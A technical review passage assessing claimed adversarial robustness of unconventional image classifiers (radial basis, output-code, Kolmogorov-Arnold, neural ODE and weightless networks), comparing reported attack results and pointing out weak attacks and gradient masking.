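The PGD attack clearly worked poorly, since it left the ReLU network with 67.4% accuracy while ten steps of iterated FGSM left it with almost none. The PGD attack followed the gradient itself rather than its sign, using an optimizer that adjusted the step size. RBFI's 93.3% accuracy under this attack is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

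Iterated FGSM works on ReLU networks but may fail on RBFI units for the same reason ordinary training failed on them. De Alfaro acknowledges that the gradient near a valid image gives only limited information about where adversarial examples lie.

The paper describes each attack as following the gradient of the loss, but doesn't specify whether that gradient was computed with pseudo-derivatives or true derivatives. De Alfaro's software builds the pseudo-derivatives into the units, so an attack run through the same code would have used them by default. If the attacks used true derivatives instead, each of the 512 units in the first layer would pass a gradient to only one pixel, so FGSM would leave at least 272 of the 784 pixels unchanged.

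De Alfaro also calculated how much the whole network can amplify a change to its input, which gives a small robustness guarantee. With scaling factors of at most 3, each layer can enlarge the biggest change to its inputs by a factor of up to 2.57, or about 44 over four layers. If the correct class outputs 1 and every other class outputs 0, the two outputs can't meet until some pixel changes by about 1/88, or 0.011. The network probably withstands larger changes than this cautious estimate, but the claimed 0.3 is about 27 times as large. Running iterated FGSM with each kind of derivative, and then the gradient-free Boundary Attack, would narrow the gap.

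### Fixed targets for deep features

Other researchers changed only the last step of a conventional network, so that it compares the network's features with a fixed target for each class. The original LeNet-5 did this in 1998, before adversarial examples were known, using a small black-and-white drawing of each character as the target.

The code-word ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke is one example. Verma and Swami (2019) based it on error-correcting output codes, with each network predicting one bit. If any two codewords differ in at least θ bits, the ensemble can tolerate

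$$\left\lfloor\frac{\theta-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong bits. With θ = 8, it still gives the right answer when three bits are wrong.

Mustafa and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a prototype conformity loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a learned centre and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. Pang and colleagues (2020) instead fixed the centres in advance, spread as far apart as possible, and called them Max-Mahalanobis centres. Their loss penalizes the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class.

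The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, in percent.

| Output rule | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | Under 5 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32 | 0.3 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | 24 | Under 0.5 |

The low figure for the prototype loss comes from Croce and Hein's tests with AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues designed the other two stronger attacks. For the codes, they removed a numerically unstable chain of operations after the networks' outputs.

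The Max-Mahalanobis network had a similar problem. Its class scores are based on distances from the centres, and the largest was typically near 0 while the rest were near −200. Such a gap makes the softmax's gradient vanish, as in many binarized networks, but dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimized

$$\|g(x') - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

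for each wrong class i in turn. This is the same remedy as using log-distances for a radial basis unit, and it reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

### Moving the features

These output rules fail because the attacker doesn't change the features directly. The attacker changes the image, and the layers in between may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. Suppose those layers can stretch a change by up to a factor of S. The guarantee for the shallow network then becomes

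$$\delta < \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}}}{2S}.$$

If the features are at a distance of 1 from the right centre and 9 from the nearest wrong one, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 4 when S = 1, but only up to 0.04 when S = 100.

Spreading the centres further apart doesn't necessarily help, because the network can scale up its features to match. Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out that changing λ in their loss only rescales the best solution. If all the distances and the rejection threshold are ten times as large, the network gives the same answers and the same adversarial examples fool it.

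An attacker can also copy the features of a real image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a CIFAR-10 defence that applied both a generative classifier and a detector to features from a VGG network. They chose a clean image x_t of a different class and minimized

$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where Φ gives the features. The attack succeeded every time. Once the features match closely, anything computed from them also matches, including a distance, a codeword or a decision to reject. A distance rule can therefore protect a network only if small changes to the image can't move the features far.

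### Codes with a separate network for each bit

Verma and Swami's networks shared most of their layers in groups of four, so an attacker could change the features of four bits at once. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) gave each bit its own network. They also removed the unstable operations and attacked the codes with several versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

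The table shows their results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Each entry under attack is the lowest accuracy any of their attacks reached, with a budget of 0.031 in the L-infinity norm or 1.0 in the L2 norm.

| Ensemble | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, averaged | 90.9 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 16-bit code, features shared by four bits | 88.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
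| 16-bit code, features shared by two bits | 87.5 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 85.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| 32-bit code, separate networks | 86.6 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 64-bit code, separate networks | 87.5 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

This is a strong result for networks with no adversarial training, and the baseline of 16 ordinary networks is well matched in size. Robustness also improved steadily as the bits shared fewer features, which fits the explanation. The longer codes were less robust even though they tolerate more wrong bits, so correcting more errors doesn't seem to explain the gain. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the 16-bit code gives its networks more varied tasks, so one perturbation fools fewer of them at once.

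The true robust accuracy could be much lower than 26%. Plain PGD left the 16-bit ensemble with 41.1% accuracy, and keeping the last successful image instead of the final one reduced this to 26.4%. The attack had often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, perhaps because each step was a third of the perturbation budget. Smaller steps might reduce accuracy further.

Philippon and Gagné also don't mention targeting each wrong class in turn or restarting from several random points, both of which helped Tramèr and colleagues break the original codes. Accuracy fell to about zero when Philippon and Gagné raised the budget to 0.08, so their attack wasn't failing completely, but a weakened attack can also reduce accuracy that far at a higher budget.

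The advantage disappears if the developer uses adversarial training. When Philippon and Gagné trained each of the 16 networks on its own adversarial examples, the ensemble's accuracy under PGD rose to between 42% and 44%. Single adversarially trained networks, such as those of Mądry and colleagues and Gu and colleagues, kept 44% to 46% accuracy at about the same budget.

### Confidence far from the data

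The evidence that distance-based models can avoid being confident about inputs unlike their training data is better than the evidence that they resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98% for a maxout network, 60% for softmax regression and 0% for the shallow radial basis network.

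However, a test on random noise doesn't show what an attacker could do. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on such noise, but an FGSM step from a noise image could still fool it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) replaced this kind of test with proofs, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. They showed that scaling up an input to a ReLU network, in almost any direction, eventually makes the network nearly certain of some class. For a radial basis network with K classes and a softmax output, they proved a limit equivalent to

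$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{K}\exp\big(\alpha\,e^{-\gamma r^2}\big).$$

Here r is the distance from the input to the nearest centre, γ sets how quickly the units' outputs shrink with distance, and α measures how much the weights of two classes differ. Far from every centre, all the class scores approach zero, so the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. With 10 classes (K = 10), α = 10 and γ = 1, confidence is at most 10.01% at a distance of 3 and 12% at a distance of 2. At a distance of 1, the formula gives almost 400%, so it doesn't limit confidence there.

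The proof requires distances to be measured between images, not between deep features. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used L-BFGS to alter noise images until their deep radial basis network accepted them as a chosen digit, which took an average L2 change of about 1.1.

Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combined an accurate deep network with a guarantee of this kind. They added two simple density models, built from bell curves around centres in image space. One gives the density p_in of images like the training data, and the other gives the density p_out of everything else. If both kinds of image are equally common beforehand, the confidence can't exceed

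$$\frac{p_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}/K}{p_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}},$$

whatever the deep network computes. If p_out is 99 times p_in and there are ten classes, the limit is 10.9%. Because the densities depend only on distances, Meinke and Hein could also prove a limit for every image within some radius of a noise image, so no attack inside that region can produce a confident answer.

The ratio reverses near a real photograph. If p_in is 99 times p_out, the limit on confidence is 99.1%, which barely restricts the deep network. A typical adversarial example stays in that region because it differs so little from a real image.

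## What has been found for Kolmogorov-Arnold, continuous-depth and weightless networks?

A radial basis unit has a curve of fixed shape, which training can only move and stretch. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, learns the shape as well. In a conventional network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and every unit applies the same activation function to the sum. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned function φ, and the unit just adds up the results:

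$$y_j = \sum_i \varphi_{ij}(x_i).$$

Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable. The one-variable functions in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network are usually splines, curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots.

### The smoothness argument for KANs

Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, explain why this design might resist attack. A KAN spreads a complicated function over many simple curves, so no single curve needs to be steep. That could keep the network's Lipschitz constant low, which would limit how much the network can amplify a small change to its input.

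Even if every curve in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is gentle, small changes across many curves can add up to a large one. If a unit reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image and no curve has a slope above 0.1, changing every pixel by 32/255 can shift the sum by up to about 9.8. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same build-up for linear units. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem doesn't help, because it guarantees continuous curves but not gentle ones.

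Alter and colleagues trained KANs and conventional networks of three sizes and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, several query-based attacks and AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was 32/255 on greyscale images and 8/255 on colour ones. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST, in percent, without adversarial training.

| Networks | Parameters in millions (KAN, conventional) | PGD, KAN | PGD, conventional | AutoAttack, KAN | AutoAttack, conventional |
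|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Fully connected, medium | 4.7, 5.0 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, large | 35.7, 33.7 | 1.64 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional, small | 27.1, 26.3 | 4.52 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional, medium | 58.6, 53.6 | 29.88 | 0.00 | 14.78 | 0.00 |
| Convolutional, large | 120.6, 110.7 | 31.28 | 0.01 | 18.89 | 0.00 |

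Alter and colleagues conclude that small and medium KANs have no consistent advantage but that large ones are markedly more robust. For fully connected networks, the evidence that large KANs are more robust comes from the weaker attacks. The large KAN kept 37.8% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 9.6% for the conventional network, and 24.2% under Square Attack, compared with 2.4%. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every fully connected KAN to zero on all three datasets.

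When the PGD attack ended, the loss of the large fully connected KANs was still rising steadily, while the other networks' losses had levelled off. Alter and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but Pintor and colleagues count a still-rising loss as one sign that an attack needs more steps.

The evidence for convolutional KANs is much stronger. The large one kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a conventional network with the same clean accuracy (99.5%) fell to zero. Their total parameter counts make the two networks look more evenly matched than they were, because most of the parameters in both are in ordinary fully connected layers at the end. Judging by the parameter counts, the KANs' convolutional layers had two to nine times as many parameters as the conventional ones. The perturbation budget was also less than half the usual 0.3 for MNIST.

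The advantage didn't extend to harder images. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every convolutional network of either type to zero. On SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, all of them fell below 1%.

With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the large convolutional KAN kept 35.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.0% for the conventional network. The KAN also led under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the baseline was weak. Conventional networks adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues kept 44% to 46% at about the same perturbation budget.

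A test of different splines only partly supports the smoothness argument. Higher-order splines, which join more smoothly at the knots, made small and medium KANs more robust. But in large KANs, where the advantage was expected, the lowest-order splines did well instead.

### Newer evidence on KANs

In *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied KANs that use other kinds of curve, such as sine waves or Chebyshev polynomials. They used a standard momentum attack on MNIST to make adversarial examples against a sine-wave KAN. These fooled that network every time, but fooled seven other KANs and a conventional network only about 7% of the time on average.

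Wang and colleagues' attack, AdvKAN, raised this average to 58%. It trains a conventional network to produce examples that fool two hardened copies of the source KAN, then combines the gradients of the conventional network and the original KAN. Wang and colleagues think ordinary attacks transfer poorly because KANs have steep, uneven loss surfaces, which is the opposite of what the smoothness argument implies. They suggest that the curves oscillate or have derivatives that jump at the knots. Oscillation seems more likely, because the slope of a cubic spline doesn't jump at a knot.

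Alter and colleagues' earlier study found a similar result. Adversarial examples made on its small conventional network fooled the medium fully connected KAN on 68% of MNIST images, while examples made on the small KAN fooled it on only 28%. A transfer test that used another KAN as the substitute would therefore make KANs look safer than they are.

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested three recent KAN designs for images. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to between 2% and 8%, and adversarial training raised it to between 37% and 55%. The benchmark includes no conventional networks, so it can't show whether KANs are more robust than they are.

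Even these figures may be too high. Meymani and Razavi-Far call them meaningful lower-bound estimates because extra PGD steps made little difference, but an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. On SVHN, the undefended networks kept 61% to 72% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack with no fixed limit on perturbation size, which should have fooled them on nearly every image. Either the attack was badly tuned or the gradients it relied on were misleading. The benchmark includes no gradient-free attack, which could help show which explanation is right.

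The benchmark's certificates are also doubtful. It reports an average certified L2 radius of 1.18 for one CIFAR-10 network, using randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.25 and a stated 64 noisy copies per image. Even if the network gives all 64 copies the same label, that supports a radius of only about 0.32 at 99.9% confidence.

Meymani and Razavi-Far also review earlier comparisons of KANs with conventional networks, and the results conflict. In one, by Djosic and colleagues (2024), a conventional network did best under FGSM, while KANs built from sine waves and Chebyshev polynomials did best under PGD. If those KANs have the steepest loss surfaces, they may have done well because PGD failed to find strong attacks on them.

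### Networks that solve a differential equation

A residual network changes its internal state z a little at each layer, by adding f(z). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, makes this change continuous:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,t), \qquad z(0)=z_{\text{in}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}}=z(1).$$

A numerical solver approximates the solution in small steps. The simplest, Euler's method, repeatedly replaces z with z + h f(z, t), where h is the step size. With h = 1, each step is a layer of a residual network.

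Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) claimed in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust. They compared them with convolutional networks that had about the same number of parameters. The table shows each network's accuracy, in percent, on images it had classified correctly before the attack. The networks in the PGD rows were trained on both clean and noisy images.

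| Dataset | Attack | Convolutional | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0 | 42.1 |
| SVHN | FGSM, 8/255 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| MNIST | PGD, 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| SVHN | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

The neural ODE is ahead in every row, though by only about one point under PGD on ImageNet photographs. The networks were small, with at most about 280,000 parameters. Their parameter counts were matched, but the neural ODE used more computation because it applied its central layers ten times per image, while the convolutional network applied them once.

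Yan and colleagues explain the result by noting that two solutions of such an equation never cross. If z is a single number, the path from a slightly altered input stays between the paths on either side of it, but those paths can move apart. Under dz/dt = 5z, for example, the gap between any two paths grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, between t = 0 and t = 1. If z has more than one dimension, a path can also go around its neighbours.

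### How a solver can hide the gradient

Many solvers estimate the error of each step and retry with a smaller step if the error exceeds a tolerance. The number of steps therefore depends on the input, and the output can jump when that number changes.

A solver for dz/dt = z might compare one Euler step of size 1 with two of size 0.5. From a starting value z, one step gives 2z and two steps give 2.25z. If the solver accepts a difference of up to 0.25, it takes one step for z up to 1 and two steps beyond that. Raising z from 0.99 to 1.01 then moves the output from 1.98 to 2.27, a change of 0.29. The gradient at 0.99 would give a change of 0.04. This tolerance is unusually loose, but a tighter one still produces jumps, which are smaller and more frequent.

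Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found remarkable robustness in a neural ODE they designed, called SONet, but concluded that most of it might come from obfuscated gradients. SONet's weights form a skew-symmetric matrix. Without the activation function, such a system only rotates its state, so two nearby inputs stay equally close. They also gave a stability proof for the full system, but they didn't specify how small a perturbation must be for the guarantee to apply.

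Without adversarial training, a residual network with only its first layer replaced by this block reached 91.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031. A comparable residual network with adversarial training reached 76.3% and 45.2%. Huang and colleagues then traced the robustness mainly to solvers with adaptive step sizes. These solvers interfered with PGD but not with the Carlini-Wagner attack or SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs.

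The solver may not be the only cause. The Carlini-Wagner attack also follows a gradient through the solver, so that gradient must contain some useful information. The attack's loss compares class scores directly, whereas PGD's cross-entropy loss can fail when a network is very confident, as it did on many binarized networks.

The explanation doesn't apply to the networks of Yan and colleagues, who used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. This solver takes the same ten steps for every image, so it introduces no jumps. The networks' smaller advantage could be real, but it still needs testing with a gradient-free attack and a baseline that uses the same amount of computation.

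Deep equilibrium models apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, reaching a state z where z = f(z, x) for the image x. The usual gradient is correct only if the iterations have reached this state exactly. Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) found that adversarially trained models often needed more iterations to settle, or didn't settle at all, so standard attacks used misleading gradients. They built attacks that use gradients estimated from the intermediate iterations. Under these attacks on CIFAR-10, the models were about as robust as conventional deep networks of similar size.

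### Networks made of lookup tables

A weightless network has no weighted sums to differentiate. The best-known design, WiSARD, turns each pixel into one or more bits and divides the bits into groups in a fixed, random-looking pattern. Each class has one lookup table per group, and the group's bits form an address in that table. Training writes a 1 at every address that the class's training images produce. To classify a new image, the network counts how many of each class's tables contain a 1 at the address the image produces, then picks the class with the highest count.

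Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, tested a weightless network with 50 tables per class and 48-bit addresses. It classified about 95% of MNIST digits correctly. A change to an image has no effect unless it moves a pixel across a threshold, which may make such networks seem naturally robust. But flipping a single bit produces a different address, which may never have occurred in the table's training data.

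The attacks targeted a small conventional network trained to imitate the weightless one, with an L-infinity budget of 0.15. With one bit per pixel, FGSM fooled the imitation on 89% of images, and only 3.9% of those examples also fooled the weightless network. Across all settings, the attacks fooled the imitation on 89% to 95% of images.

They then attacked the weightless network directly with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. Each move pushes one pixel just across a threshold, and the goal is to reduce the correct class's lead in the count. They limited the total change to an L2 distance of 3. The table gives success rates in percent. The transfer columns cover only examples that had fooled the imitation, and the last column covers images that the weightless network had classified correctly.

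| Bits per pixel | Pixels that can change at 0.15 | FGSM transfer | Best transfer attack | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 60.2 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 74.9 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 21.2 | 31.0 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 23.6 | 39.7 | 94.8 |

More bits make the network easier to fool because they put more thresholds within reach, but they change its clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With one bit, turning a black pixel "on" means raising it from 0 to 0.5, and an L2 budget of 3 allows 36 such changes. With six bits, the first threshold is at 1/7, and the same budget allows 441 changes.

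The difference between 3.9% and 60.2% comes from both the better attack and the budgets, which allow different changes. No attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.15 can push a black pixel past a threshold at 0.5. A direct attack under the same L-infinity budget would be a fairer comparison. It would also be easy with one bit per pixel, since an average image has only about 23 pixels that can change, and a computer can check all of the roughly 8 million combinations.

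Coutinho and colleagues also derived a certificate. Each table whose address changes can take one vote from the correct class and give one to a rival, so the answer cannot change if the correct class leads by more than twice the number of tables that can change. At a budget of 0.15 and one bit per pixel, roughly 38 of the 50 tables would contain a changeable pixel in a typical image. The correct class would need a lead of more than 76 votes, which is impossible with 50 tables, so the certificate is useful only at much smaller budgets.

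The position of the thresholds matters as well as their number. A related network, BTHOWeN, places them where pixel values are most common in the training data. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel reduced its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same network was still 94.3% accurate.

The only conventional network in these tests was the imitation. It faced direct gradient attacks at a budget of 0.15, while the weightless network faced only transferred examples at that budget. The direct search ran only on the weightless network. Because the two networks didn't face the same kind of attack, the tests don't show whether weightless networks have an advantage. The direct search also gives a weak upper bound on robustness, because it doesn't recover the budget used on a pixel that it later moves back.

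### When the stronger attacks arrived

A 2024 study made the robustness claim for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) and also tested it with standard attacks. Its AutoAttack results contradicted the broader claim about large networks. Convolutional KANs' lead on MNIST held under AutoAttack. The attack designed for KANs in 2025 tests whether adversarial examples transfer between models, so that lead has not been tested against a white-box attack designed around the networks' splines.

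Yan and colleagues also reported standard attacks alongside their claim. The attacks that revealed gradient masking came a year later and were run on a different neural ODE with a different kind of solver, so they left the original claim largely untested.

For weightless networks, by contrast, Coutinho and colleagues ran the transfer attack and the direct search in the same study, so they didn't have to rely on the low transfer rate as the main evidence of robustness. If they had stopped after running FGSM on the imitation, they could have reported that the network resisted 96% of the adversarial examples.
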